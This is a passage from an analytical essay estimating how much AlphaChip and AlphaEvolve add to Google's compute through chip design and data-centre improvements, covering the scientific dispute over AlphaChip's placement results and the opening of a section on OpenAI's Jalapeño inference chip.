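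Google has not published a direct measurement of AlphaChip's effect. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* credits the method with faster design and higher-performance chips, but its text gives no figures for speed, power or time saved. Google's engineers could measure the effect by finishing two layouts of the same TPU, one with AlphaChip's blocks and one with human-made blocks, and comparing them in simulation.

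### What an earlier chip is worth

AlphaChip could also add compute by bringing a chip into use sooner, even if the chip is no better. Google announced Ironwood in April 2025 and its eighth generation in April 2026. If performance per watt doubles every year, as a rough guide, receiving a chip one month early is worth

2^(1/12) − 1 = 5.9%

for that month. On the same assumption, the 1.6% gain from shorter wires is worth only about eight days. Saving even a few weeks could therefore matter more than improving the layout.

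The number of weeks AlphaChip saves on a whole chip is unknown, but it is probably much smaller than the difference between six hours and several weeks on a single block. Engineers can work on many blocks at once, and the chip isn't finished until the last block is. If people still place the slowest block, laying out the others faster doesn't bring the tape-out date forward. After placement, Google also sends the design to another company for detailed routing and further timing work. Google announced Trillium in 2024, more than a year after the October 2022 tape-out, when AlphaChip's part was already done.

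The saving in labour also looks modest. Mirhoseini and colleagues estimated that the method could save thousands of hours of human effort per TPU generation. The low end of Krishna and colleagues' estimate for a leading-edge chip is 200 engineers working for 18 months. At 2,000 hours a year each, they would spend 600,000 hours, so saving 5,000 would cut the total by less than 1%.

Finishing one chip early gives a one-off advantage if its successor still arrives on the original date. The gain compounds only if each project also starts sooner. If each project started when the previous one ended and took 23 months instead of 24, progress would be about 4% faster. But Google works on several chips at once. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts four new TPU systems in a single year. So placing one chip faster does not necessarily bring the next one forward, although it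 does free engineers to work on it.

Fast placement might also lead to better chips indirectly. Mirhoseini and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that chips take so long to design that engineers have to guess what AI models will need two to five years later. A shorter design cycle would make those guesses easier. They added in the *Nature* paper that architects could try many more architectures if each one no longer needed months of layout work. A change of architecture can improve a chip far more than moving its memories. But the team presented this as an opportunity and reported no chip that had benefited from it.

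### The way back to AlphaChip

The gains compound only if the extra compute improves chip design, and AlphaChip itself would benefit little from it. Pre-training took 20 graphics processors 48 hours, or 960 processor-hours, and fine-tuning took at most another 96 per block. Goldie and colleagues cite experiments in which more processors made training faster and the final layouts better, but the largest setting used only eight, far fewer than Google could already use.

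The loop gain from AlphaChip alone must therefore be very small. Its wirelength advantage over engineers nearly doubled between the v5e and Trillium, from 3.2% to 6.2%. With the invented shares above, that increase would provide a little under 0.8% more compute. If the advantage measures the tool's quality, a 1% better AlphaChip yields roughly 0.01% more compute, compared with 0.2% in the earlier illustration. Even if 1% more compute made AlphaChip 1% better, k would be only about 0.01. Getting chips sooner would raise k by an unknown amount.

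A stronger loop would have to involve other systems and people. Google trains its general-purpose Gemini models on TPUs, and Marini describes a "continuous loop" in which AI researchers influence hardware design and the hardware speeds up their research. AlphaChip contributes to that loop whenever it helps Google produce a better TPU or finish one sooner, but how much the next chip improves then depends mainly on what the researchers and their newer models can do.

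## The dispute over AlphaChip's results

The estimates of gains so far compare AlphaChip with Google's engineers. Its contribution to the chip loop depends on how it compares with the best other tool Google could have used. If a commercial placer or simulated annealing would have given Google equally good layouts, AlphaChip added hardly any compute, and rivals could get the same benefit by buying a licence. Chip-design researchers have argued about this since 2021, and their dispute has led to an investigation by *Nature* and a lawsuit against Google.

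### The "Stronger Baselines" manuscript

The first challenge came from inside Google in 2022, when the engineer Satrajit Chatterjee and several co-authors wrote *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*. They argued that the *Nature* paper had compared AlphaChip with a poor version of simulated annealing. Their own version could rearrange macros in two more ways and started from a better layout.

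Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and former University of Michigan professor, summarised the results in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), a long critique of Google's work. He reports that in tests on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits, the improved annealing usually beat AlphaChip when both had the same computing resources. Pre-training made little difference. On the public circuits, AlphaChip's estimated wirelength was about 20% worse than that of older methods. Markov partly blames the grid on which AlphaChip places macros. In one circuit, the grid pushed many small macros apart, and the estimated wirelength was 60% higher than with RePlAce, the academic placer from the *Nature* comparison.

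Goldie and colleagues reply that the manuscript's AlphaChip results were wrong. They say they gave a Google review committee short scripts that produced much better AlphaChip layouts than the manuscript reported, and that these layouts beat the manuscript's improved annealing. In February 2022 the committee decided that the manuscript's experiments did not support its conclusions, and Google declined to publish the work. Google has not released the scripts' results or the TPU blocks, so outsiders cannot check which group ran AlphaChip properly.

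### The San Diego test and Google's objections

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tried to settle the dispute by testing AlphaChip on open processor designs. Their group at the University of California, San Diego used Circuit Training, the AlphaChip code that Google released in January 2022. Google had supplied two parts only as compiled programs, so the group reverse-engineered them and wrote its own versions. On three designs, each in two manufacturing processes, a commercial placer from Cadence did best overall, followed by simulated annealing and then AlphaChip.

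Goldie and colleagues object that this was not the method described in *Nature*:

- **Pre-training.** The San Diego group trained AlphaChip from scratch on each design. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging AlphaGo before it has seen a game of Go.
- **Compute.** The group used 26 collectors, the programs that try out layouts and pass the results to the learning network, where Google had used 512. It also used half as many graphics processors.
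- **Training time.** Training curves for four of the six cases show that the group stopped before the results had levelled off.
- **Old processes.** The test chips used 45- and 12-nanometre processes, while Google's blocks were below 7. Factories often print a layer of a newer chip in several passes, which makes wiring congested at lower densities, so the weights in the reward may need to differ.

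The San Diego group trained from scratch because Google's instructions at the time said this gave results as good as those in the paper, or better, and because Google had not yet released a pre-trained model. Markov says Google's engineers reviewed the study and raised no objections, but Goldie and colleagues say they warned the group about the low compute and the reward weights, in writing and in meetings.

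### The updated test

The San Diego group then repeated the work with most of these objections in mind. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues report the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which an IEEE journal accepted in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review.

| | Google, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
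| Collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Process | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

They also trained for 400 rounds instead of the 200 that Google suggests, and if training failed on a large design, they retried up to twice. A commercial tool then placed the standard cells and routed the wires, so most of the results come from complete layouts rather than quick estimates.

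Annealing improved as well. Eighty copies of the program search in parallel, and at nine points during the run the software replaces the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. The new version uses a quarter of the processors that the group's earlier version needed.

The main test covers three designs in three processes, or nine cases. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of them, although AlphaChip trains to lower that cost. AlphaChip won the other three, all on MemPool, the largest design. Annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven cases, and RePlAce used less than AlphaChip in six. Cadence's placer used the least wire of any method in eight cases and came within 2% of annealing in the ninth.

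AlphaChip did better on total negative slack, which adds up how late signals arrive across the chip. Cheng and colleagues say it beat annealing on this measure in six of nine cases, though their table shows five. The 7-nanometre designs illustrate the mixed results. Lower values are better on every measure.

| Design | Measure | AlphaChip | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
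| Ariane | Wire (metres) | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| Ariane | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | 105 | 141 | 124 | 146 | 82 |
| BlackParrot | Wire (metres) | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.72 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| BlackParrot | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | 1,449 | 425 | 590 | 240 | 357 |
| MemPool | Wire (metres) | 27.2 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 23.3 | 24.6 |
| MemPool | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | 629 | 941 | 820 | 225 | 193 |

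The lateness figures vary a lot from run to run. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane, total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, while wirelength varied by only a few per cent. The table's figure of 141 for annealing also comes from a single run. Over ten runs, annealing averaged 94, better than AlphaChip's 105. AlphaChip's lead on timing may therefore be luck, but the differences in wirelength on Ariane and BlackParrot are too large to be luck.

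AlphaChip also needed far more computing than annealing or Cadence's placer. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, it used 21,507 CPU-hours, counting one graphics processor as ten CPUs, as the *Nature* paper did. Annealing used 896 CPU-hours and Cadence's placer used 2.64. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues give, AlphaChip's run would cost about $2,100 and annealing's about $36. Neither sum matters much in a chip project that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Time could matter more, because AlphaChip took 64 hours and Cadence's placer took 20 minutes. Architects comparing many possible chips would do better with Cadence's placer, unless the layouts AlphaChip makes instantly, without fine-tuning, are good enough.

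### Google's own test case

Cheng and colleagues also used the only 7-nanometre design Google has published, its version of Ariane. The file lacks timing information, so they could compare only proxy cost and estimated wirelength. Their AlphaChip runs reached a slightly better proxy cost than the best run Google had posted, which is good evidence that they were training it correctly. The layout from annealing still needed 14% less wire than AlphaChip's, and the one from Cadence's placer needed 21% less. AlphaChip's layout needed slightly more wire than the human one.

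If the same gap existed on TPU blocks, Google would have saved more wire with Cadence's placer than with AlphaChip. AlphaChip's 6.2% saving over Google's engineers on Trillium would then be smaller than the saving Google passed up. Nobody has published a test of whether the gap exists there.

Pre-training was most useful on a very large block. The group joined four copies of Ariane into a design with 532 macros, because Google says it has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500. Training from scratch failed on this design, but fine-tuning Google's pre-trained model worked after 189 hours. Annealing took ten hours and produced a layout with 12% less wire. On a single copy of Ariane, AlphaChip reached a good layout about as quickly from scratch as with pre-training.

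### Objections that remain

Cheng and colleagues believe they have answered every objection from Goldie and colleagues. They seem to have dealt with the objections about peer review and training time, and by using 7-nanometre designs they largely answered the one about old processes. They also answered a complaint that Cadence's placer was newer than AlphaChip by testing the placer's 2019 version, which used 13% less wire than AlphaChip on the 7-nanometre Ariane.

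The largest gap is in the training data. Google's released model was trained on TPU blocks, which may have little in common with open-source processors, and The Decoder reported that Google recommends pre-training on blocks from one's own application. The San Diego group pre-trained on shifted and mirrored versions of its test designs, and the layouts were worse than with Google's model. But mirrored copies are a poor substitute for twenty different blocks from the same family of chips. When the group used a wider set of MemPool variants, pre-training failed to converge. A chipmaker with a long history of similar designs might get better results, but outsiders can't test that because they don't have Google's blocks.

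The difference between 256 and 512 collectors probably matters less. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Google engineers indicating that extra collectors speed up training without improving the final layout, and they let their own runs take longer.

The group also left out DREAMPlace, a newer program for placing standard cells that Google now recommends using with AlphaChip. It tried AlphaChip with DREAMPlace on three designs, but the journal's reviewers advised against including the results, which are on GitHub instead. Leaving DREAMPlace out makes sense for a test of what Google claimed in 2021, but the omission matters to someone deciding whether to use AlphaChip today.

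### The reward and later placement systems

One explanation for AlphaChip's weak results is that the proxy cost it learns to reduce is a poor guide to the quality of the finished layout. Cheng and colleagues took 30 good AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane and checked whether a lower proxy cost went with a better finished layout. They used a rank correlation, in which 1 means that two measures put the layouts in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 for wirelength and 0.32 for power, but only 0.05 for the worst delay and 0.09 for total lateness.

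Goldie and colleagues had answered a similar finding in the 2023 study by arguing that a weak positive correlation can be enough, since language models also learn from a noisy signal when they predict the next word. That reply is fair for wire and power, where lowering the proxy cost should help on average, but much less convincing for timing, where a correlation of 0.05 gives AlphaChip almost nothing to learn from. More training would not fix this, because even a network that lowered the proxy cost perfectly would still produce chips with unpredictable timing.

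Later researchers have tried other rewards. MaskPlace gives the agent feedback after it places each macro, whereas AlphaChip gives it only once the layout is complete. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, argue that most such systems still fall short of human experts because they optimize mainly for short wires. Experts also consider goals that are hard to express as a formula, such as avoiding awkward notches and wasted space between macros.

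Chen and colleagues, at Nanjing University and Huawei, therefore learned the reward from expert layouts. Their method assumes that the expert placed the macros in a finished layout one at a time, in a certain order. For each step, it trains a model to score the expert's position for a macro higher than a random legal one. A placement agent then learns to earn high scores from that model. With 50 expert-assisted layouts of a single design, the agent came close to expert quality on that design. On a very different chip, one version of the reward model was much worse at recognising the expert's choices.

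This approach could let a chipmaker reuse its old layouts, much as Google reuses TPU blocks. But an agent rewarded for copying experts has no obvious way to surpass them. The evidence for other learning methods is also mixed. Markov cites a 2024 comparison of seven placement techniques on 20 circuits, where the machine learning techniques did worse than RePlAce and other optimisation programs. Cheng and colleagues say that most papers on reinforcement learning for placement use old contest circuits and never measure a finished layout.

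### Google's unpublished comparisons

Google's best evidence that AlphaChip outperforms commercial tools is a blind study of 20 TPU blocks, in which AlphaChip beat two such tools. Goldie and colleagues report that engineers ranked the layouts and seven other experts reviewed the rankings before anyone revealed which method had produced each layout.

AlphaChip's scores, 13 to 4 and 15 to 1, are unlikely to be due to luck. If the methods were equally good, the first score or a better one would occur about once in 40 tries, and the second about once in 4,000. The uncertainty is about the set-up, because Google has not said how it chose the blocks or how much effort went into configuring the commercial tools. According to Markov, Chatterjee's lawsuit alleges that Google had obtained better results from commercial tools before it submitted the paper to *Nature*.

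The licence terms that kept Google from publishing the full comparison may be less of an obstacle now. Cadence let the San Diego group publish the scripts the group used to measure its layouts, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to a change in vendors' policies since late 2022. Google could ask for similar permission.

Both sets of results could be right. The TPU blocks in the blind study probably resembled AlphaChip's training blocks more than the San Diego processors did. Markov himself suggests that Google may benefit from AlphaChip when it revises an existing design, because follow-up work at Google found that pre-training on earlier versions of a block improved the layouts somewhat. An advantage limited to TPUs would be useless to most chipmakers but could still help Google use AI to improve the chips that run its AI. The "Stronger Baselines" manuscript counts against this explanation,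 since its tests, which included TPU blocks, favoured annealing.

The other argument for AlphaChip is that Google keeps using it. Markov answers that companies often use their own tools even when better ones exist (known as dogfooding). He adds that many blocks on a chip don't limit its speed, so a mediocre layout of those blocks does no harm. Goldie and colleagues call this suggestion absurd. They say that Google's chips are a multibillion-dollar project and that the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after its layouts measured better than those of human experts.

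Google's use of AlphaChip grew over three TPU generations, so dogfooding is unlikely to be the full explanation. Engineers under pressure to deliver a chip would have little reason to accept more and more bad layouts. But their choice shows only that the layouts were good enough, or better than what the team would otherwise have used. A company that had switched from manual layout to Cadence's placer might have been just as satisfied.

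### Was the *Nature* paper sound?

Besides saying that AlphaChip loses to other tools, Markov says that the *Nature* paper reported results selectively and left out details that readers needed. He also says its results may have benefited from overlap between training and test blocks. Goldie and colleagues deny all these accusations and say he provides no evidence of misconduct.

The original paper did not mention that, before running AlphaChip, Google used rough component positions from a commercial tool to help sort standard cells into clusters. The 2023 San Diego study found that the positions could shorten the wires by up to 10%, which suggested that the commercial tool accounted for some of AlphaChip's success. Goldie and colleagues answered that the study had made the comparison unfair by placing every component in one corner. When they removed the step on a TPU block, wirelength changed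 by less than 1%. The updated San Diego test also found no benefit from the positions. Google should have described the step, but it does not seem to explain AlphaChip's results.

The charge that the training and test blocks overlapped remains a suspicion. Markov reasons that pre-training helps most on similar designs and that, because Google has not released the blocks, nobody can rule out that the test blocks closely resembled the training blocks. Such a resemblance would weaken the claim that AlphaChip works on unfamiliar chips, but it would matter less for Google, which designs a new chip in the same family every year or two.

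Markov's criticism of the timing results is stronger. He notes that the *Nature* paper reported improvements in noisy timing measures on five blocks without testing whether they could be due to chance. In Cheng and colleagues' nine runs from scratch, the worst delay had a standard deviation of about 30 trillionths of a second. AlphaChip's lead over the engineers was smaller than that on three of the five *Nature* blocks, though timing on TPU blocks may vary less between runs. AlphaChip did lead on all five, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if its layouts and the engineers' were equally good.

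Outsiders can run AlphaChip but still cannot repeat the paper's main comparison with the alternatives, because Google's public release, Circuit Training, lacks the TPU blocks and Google's annealing code. Communications of the ACM reported in 2023 that Google had offered the code "upon reasonable request" and later posted Circuit Training online. Goldie and colleagues say that the release fully reproduces the method and that another Google team replicated the results before publishing the code. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the paper's claims as of November 2025.

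### Editors, disclosures and the courts

In September 2023, *Nature* warned readers about doubts over the paper's performance claims and said its editors were investigating. Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the San Diego group, retracted a commentary in the same journal that had praised the work, as Data Center Dynamics recounted in *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. According to the retraction notice, new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment. Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the programs Google had claimed to beat, so he had a professional interest in the outcome as well as unusual expertise.

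*Nature* finished its review in April 2024. According to Goldie and colleagues, one of its chief editors wrote that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September the journal published an addendum with more detail about the method and removed its warning. Markov responded that the addendum addressed none of the major concerns. *Nature*'s decision is still substantial evidence against the accusations of fraud, since an editor who believed them would have had grounds to retract the paper. It provides little evidence about how AlphaChip compares with Cadence's placer, because the paper included no comparison with commercial software.

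Markov's critique has also come under investigation by its publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which by 2026 had attached an expression of concern saying that it was examining the article's content and the transparency of its disclosures. Goldie and colleagues allege that Markov helped write "Stronger Baselines" and then presented it in his critique as another group's independent evidence. They also say he failed to disclose a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. If he did help write the manuscript, his summary of it deserves less weight. His interests don't affect the San Diego measurements, and Cheng and colleagues say that other researchers have independently replicated their annealing results.

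Google dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022, around the time it refused to publish his manuscript. He sued in California, and his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) accuses Google of wrongful termination and of breaking section 1102.5 of the state's labour code, which protects whistleblowers. He also alleges that subordinates of Jeff Dean, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, led the committee that rejected his work. Goldie and colleagues point to a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee admitted he had no evidence for his suspicion of fraud. In July 2023 a judge refused Google's request to dismiss the case, ruling only that his allegations, if true, could support a claim. Whether Google retaliated against him and whether AlphaChip works are separate questions, and a court could decide one without deciding the other.

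### What would settle the question

Several researchers want Google to run AlphaChip on public test circuits. In Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi said that outsiders had been unable to verify Google's claims and that Google could have published results on such circuits. The magazine asked Google for these results and received none. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University compared placement programs on 18 chips and reported that AlphaChip used 35% more wire than RePlAce, while annealing used 17% more. His AlphaChip figures came from the San Diego group, so they are not a separate replication.

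Goldie and colleagues say they have used the public design Ariane and a set of public contest circuits from 2015. Markov replies that the contest circuits have only a few macros each. Goldie and colleagues also argue that no open design represents the newest manufacturing processes, which is a reasonable criticism of most public tests.

A retired TPU block would avoid both problems. Google taped out the v5e in August 2020, and a disguised version of one of its blocks might now have little commercial value. Google could run AlphaChip on it while Cadence's engineers and the San Diego group ran their own methods. Each team would produce several layouts, and a neutral laboratory would finish them all with the same software. Ten or twenty blocks would be much better than one because the timing results are so noisy.

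Thomas Andersen, who leads AI and machine learning work at the chip design software company Synopsys, said in 2026 that trying to use reinforcement learning to find better solutions in core electronic design automation algorithms "hasn't really panned out". Synopsys competes with AlphaChip, but it also had a commercial reason to make the approach work, since it could have sold a better placement method to its customers.

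## AlphaEvolve: a language model improving the chips and data centres it runs on

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose language models, to propose changes to a program. It tests each change and builds on the ones that work. AlphaChip does one job and barely improves with extra compute, whereas Google has applied AlphaEvolve to the software that runs its data centres, the code that trains Gemini and the circuits of its TPUs. Gemini trains on TPUs in those data centres, so these improvements can help produce the next Gemini.

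### How AlphaEvolve searches for better code

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program, with marks around the parts it may change, and an evaluator, which is a second program that runs any version of the first and returns a score. The starting program can be crude. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the cycle that follows:

1. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database to improve, and a few others as inspiration.
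2. It puts them into a prompt, along with their scores and any background the engineer has supplied.
3. A Gemini model proposes changes to particular lines.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the changes and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. The new program and its score go into the database.

Many of these cycles run at once. In the 2025 version, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. The database also keeps some weaker programs, because they may contain ideas that are useful later. On one matrix-multiplication problem, AlphaEvolve needed 15 changes to get from the starting program to the winning one.

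The team found that AlphaEvolve's results got worse when Gemini had to improve the original program every time, without seeing earlier attempts. Results also got worse when AlphaEvolve used only a small language model. A better Gemini therefore makes AlphaEvolve better, which the feedback loop depends on.

AlphaEvolve needs a program that can score each candidate solution. Language models often propose code that is wrong or slow, and a run can produce thousands of candidates, far too many for engineers to read. AlphaEvolve uses the scores to discard bad candidates and choose which ones to build on. Scoring can take a lot of computing, and the team considers 100 hours per candidate feasible, but it has to be automatic. Novikov and colleagues name this requirement as the system's main limitation because it excludes work that depends on experiments done by hand.

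The score also has to measure the right thing. AlphaChip learned from a quick estimate that barely predicted a finished chip's timing, whereas AlphaEvolve can often measure performance directly, for example by timing a kernel on a TPU. Other problems have no such obvious measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which goals and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

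### The scheduling rule

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, Borg can't give it more work, and the idle processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for choosing among the machines that have room for a job. It found a short one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c and m are the shares of the machine's free processor capacity and free memory that the job would take. Borg favours the machine with the highest score.

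Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.5, so it scores −3. A machine with 2.5 processors and 40 gigabytes free has c = 0.8 and m = 0.2, so it scores −5.25. The rule picks the first machine. The job would leave the second machine with 32 gigabytes of free memory but only half a processor to use it.

An early version of AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads. The team then tested it on more recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and Google introduced it across all its data centres. Measurements afterwards showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google had been using it for over a year when Google DeepMind announced the system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

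This result is the best supported, because Google measured it in real use. But the rule has terms only for processors and memory, not for AI chips, so it is unclear how much of the 0.7% helps Google train or run AI models.

### Faster kernels

A TPU multiplies two large matrices by dividing them into smaller tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip's memory, among other things. Engineers can search for the best size each time the shape changes, which interrupts their research, or write a general rule by hand, which is slow and difficult.

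AlphaEvolve wrote such a rule for an important kernel used to train Gemini. The team collected matrix shapes from the people who use the kernel, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and kept the other half for testing. The team scored each rule by the kernel's running time on real TPUs. Because AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes, it could not make the kernel's arithmetic incorrect. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

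A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also cut the time engineers spend tuning kernels, from several months to days according to the white paper by Novikov and colleagues, or from weeks to days according to Google DeepMind's announcement. Either way, engineers can tune kernels for a new chip much sooner.

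The largest speed-up was for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each word to the others. AlphaEvolve edited code that Google's compiler had already optimised and that engineers rarely touch. This made the attention kernel 32% faster and the steps around it 15% faster. The team tested each change on random inputs, and experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

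That result applies only to one configuration of a model that serves users on graphics processors, while most of Google's AI compute is in TPUs. Novikov and colleagues don't say how much faster the whole model became. If attention took a fifth of its running time, the 32% speedup would make the model about 5% faster.

### Circuits for new TPUs

The team also gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU.

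This result provides almost no extra compute. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the synthesis software, which turns Verilog into logic gates, found the same saving independently, so the chip would have had it anyway. The experiment did show that a language model could make a correct change to a production chip in the language its designers use.

AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says in the update that AlphaEvolve proposed a counterintuitive but efficient circuit that went into the new chips, and calls this "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The update gives no figures for power or area, and it is unclear whether Dean means the 2025 circuit or another one.

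AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better cache replacement policies, the rules for deciding which data to discard when a small, fast memory is full. An earlier effort by engineers took months. Other changes cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and by nearly 9% the storage that software takes up. Those savings help Google but have no obvious effect on AI training. AlphaEvolve has also worked on problems in DNA sequencing and power grids.

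### Where the loop closes

All four links of the chip loop are now in place, at least weakly. AlphaEvolve has improved TPU circuits, and Google has built those improvements into new chips. Vahdat lists training and serving Gemini among the uses of TPUs, which is the third link. Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, and the team's tests with a smaller model indicate that AlphaEvolve works better with a stronger language model.

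The kernel result can improve AI training sooner than a circuit change, which has to wait for the next chip to be made. Google could use the new tiling rule in training as soon as the rule passed its tests, and Google DeepMind says this kind of work has made training more efficient for the models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on.

Novikov and colleagues call the gains from this feedback "moderate" and say that improving the next version of AlphaEvolve takes on the order of months. They also suggest a more direct route, training the next Gemini on AlphaEvolve's solutions so that the model learns to produce such solutions by itself. That could improve AlphaEvolve without any extra compute.

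### How much compute the gains add

Google's compute is growing so fast that AlphaEvolve's published gains are hard to see in the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google owned computing power equal to that of 1.36 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 4.98 million a year later, about 3.7 times as much. The world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI.

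For a generous estimate, suppose that the scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's AI compute as well as its ordinary compute, and that all of this compute benefits from the 1% cut in training time. Together they give

1.007 / 0.99 = 1.017

or 1.7% more effective compute. At 3.7-fold growth a year, Google adds that much in

365 × ln(1.017) / ln(3.7) ≈ 4.7 days

Based on Epoch's ranges for the two totals, the two gains, which Google makes once and then keeps, equal about four to seven days of its usual growth.

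They are still worth having. Epoch estimates that DeepMind was using about 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One per cent of that is nearly 16,000 H100-equivalents, though only part of DeepMind's compute trains Gemini.

The same 1.7% gives a rough estimate of the loop gain, k. Suppose AlphaEvolve would otherwise find savings of that size in each round, and that 1% more compute makes its next savings 1% larger, which is probably optimistic. The extra compute from the first round then makes the second round's savings 1.7% larger, raising them from 1.7% to about 1.73%, so k is about 0.017. That is close to the 0.01 estimated for AlphaChip and far below the 0.6 that Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply for AI software research as a whole. On these numbers, AlphaEvolve's future savings would come almost entirely from engineers giving it new problems rather than from the compute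 it had already saved.

The true figure could be higher, because the calculation leaves out the attention kernel, the TPU circuits, the new cache policies and the engineering time saved. The time may matter most, since an engineer who no longer spends months on a kernel can work on something with more room for improvement. The 2025 results also came from Gemini 2.0 models, and a stronger model might find savings that they missed. But even if the missing gains were ten times as large as the published ones, k would be only about 0.19 on the same assumptions.

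### How far to trust the figures

All the infrastructure figures come from Google, which decided what to publish, and outsiders can't inspect its data centres or rerun its training code. But the comparisons are more relevant than the ones in the AlphaChip dispute, because Google measured AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule and kernels against the code it was using at the time. Another search method might have done as well, but Google's savings would still be real.

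These percentages can't be added together. The 1% cut in training time already includes the gain from the 23% faster kernel. The 0.7% applies to computing jobs across the company, and the 32% applies to one operation in one model. Even combining the 0.7% and the 1%, as in the estimate above, assumes both apply to the same machines.

Google's total growth figures don't isolate the effect of efficiency either. In November 2025, Vahdat told staff that Google needed to double its AI serving capacity every six months, as Fortune (2025) reported. A spokesperson said the company was adding capacity through more efficient hardware, software and models as well as new investment, but didn't say how much came from each. AlphaEvolve contributes to the efficiency gains, alongside many engineers and new generations of chips.

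Some results outside Google are much larger. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models using AlphaEvolve, which tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Klarna's code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which specialists had been tuning for years. Large first gains may therefore be common in code that nobody has optimised heavily, but a company can't double the speed of the same program many times.

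Google has sold access to AlphaEvolve to any cloud customer since July 2026, and the chipmaker Infineon is experimenting with it. Competitors can also build their own versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. But a competitor that copies the method still lacks Google's evaluators, and evaluating a TPU kernel requires both the chip and the code that runs on it.

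## Jalapeño: OpenAI's chip designed with help from its own models

AlphaEvolve made a small change to a chip that Google's engineers had already designed. OpenAI used its models much more widely on Jalapeño, its first chip. It announced the chip with Broadcom in June 2026 and published measurements in August. Jalapeño is built for inference (running trained models to answer requests) rather than for training new ones.

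Inference has two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During this second phase the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed tends to be the limit. Jalapeño has 64 groups of cores, each paired with its own slice of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. This keeps data close to the cores that use it, which saves time and energy.

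### Results against Nvidia's chips

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with two of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, the GB200 and the newer GB300, on three public models. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The last two columns give Jalapeño's time first and Nvidia's second.

| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's peak work per watt | Time for a full response (seconds) | Shortest time per token (milliseconds) |
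|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times higher | 1.03 / 1.80 | 0.69 / 1.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times higher | 1.65 / 5.99 | 1.43 / 5.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times higher | 1.56 / 5.31 | 1.44 / 5.48 |

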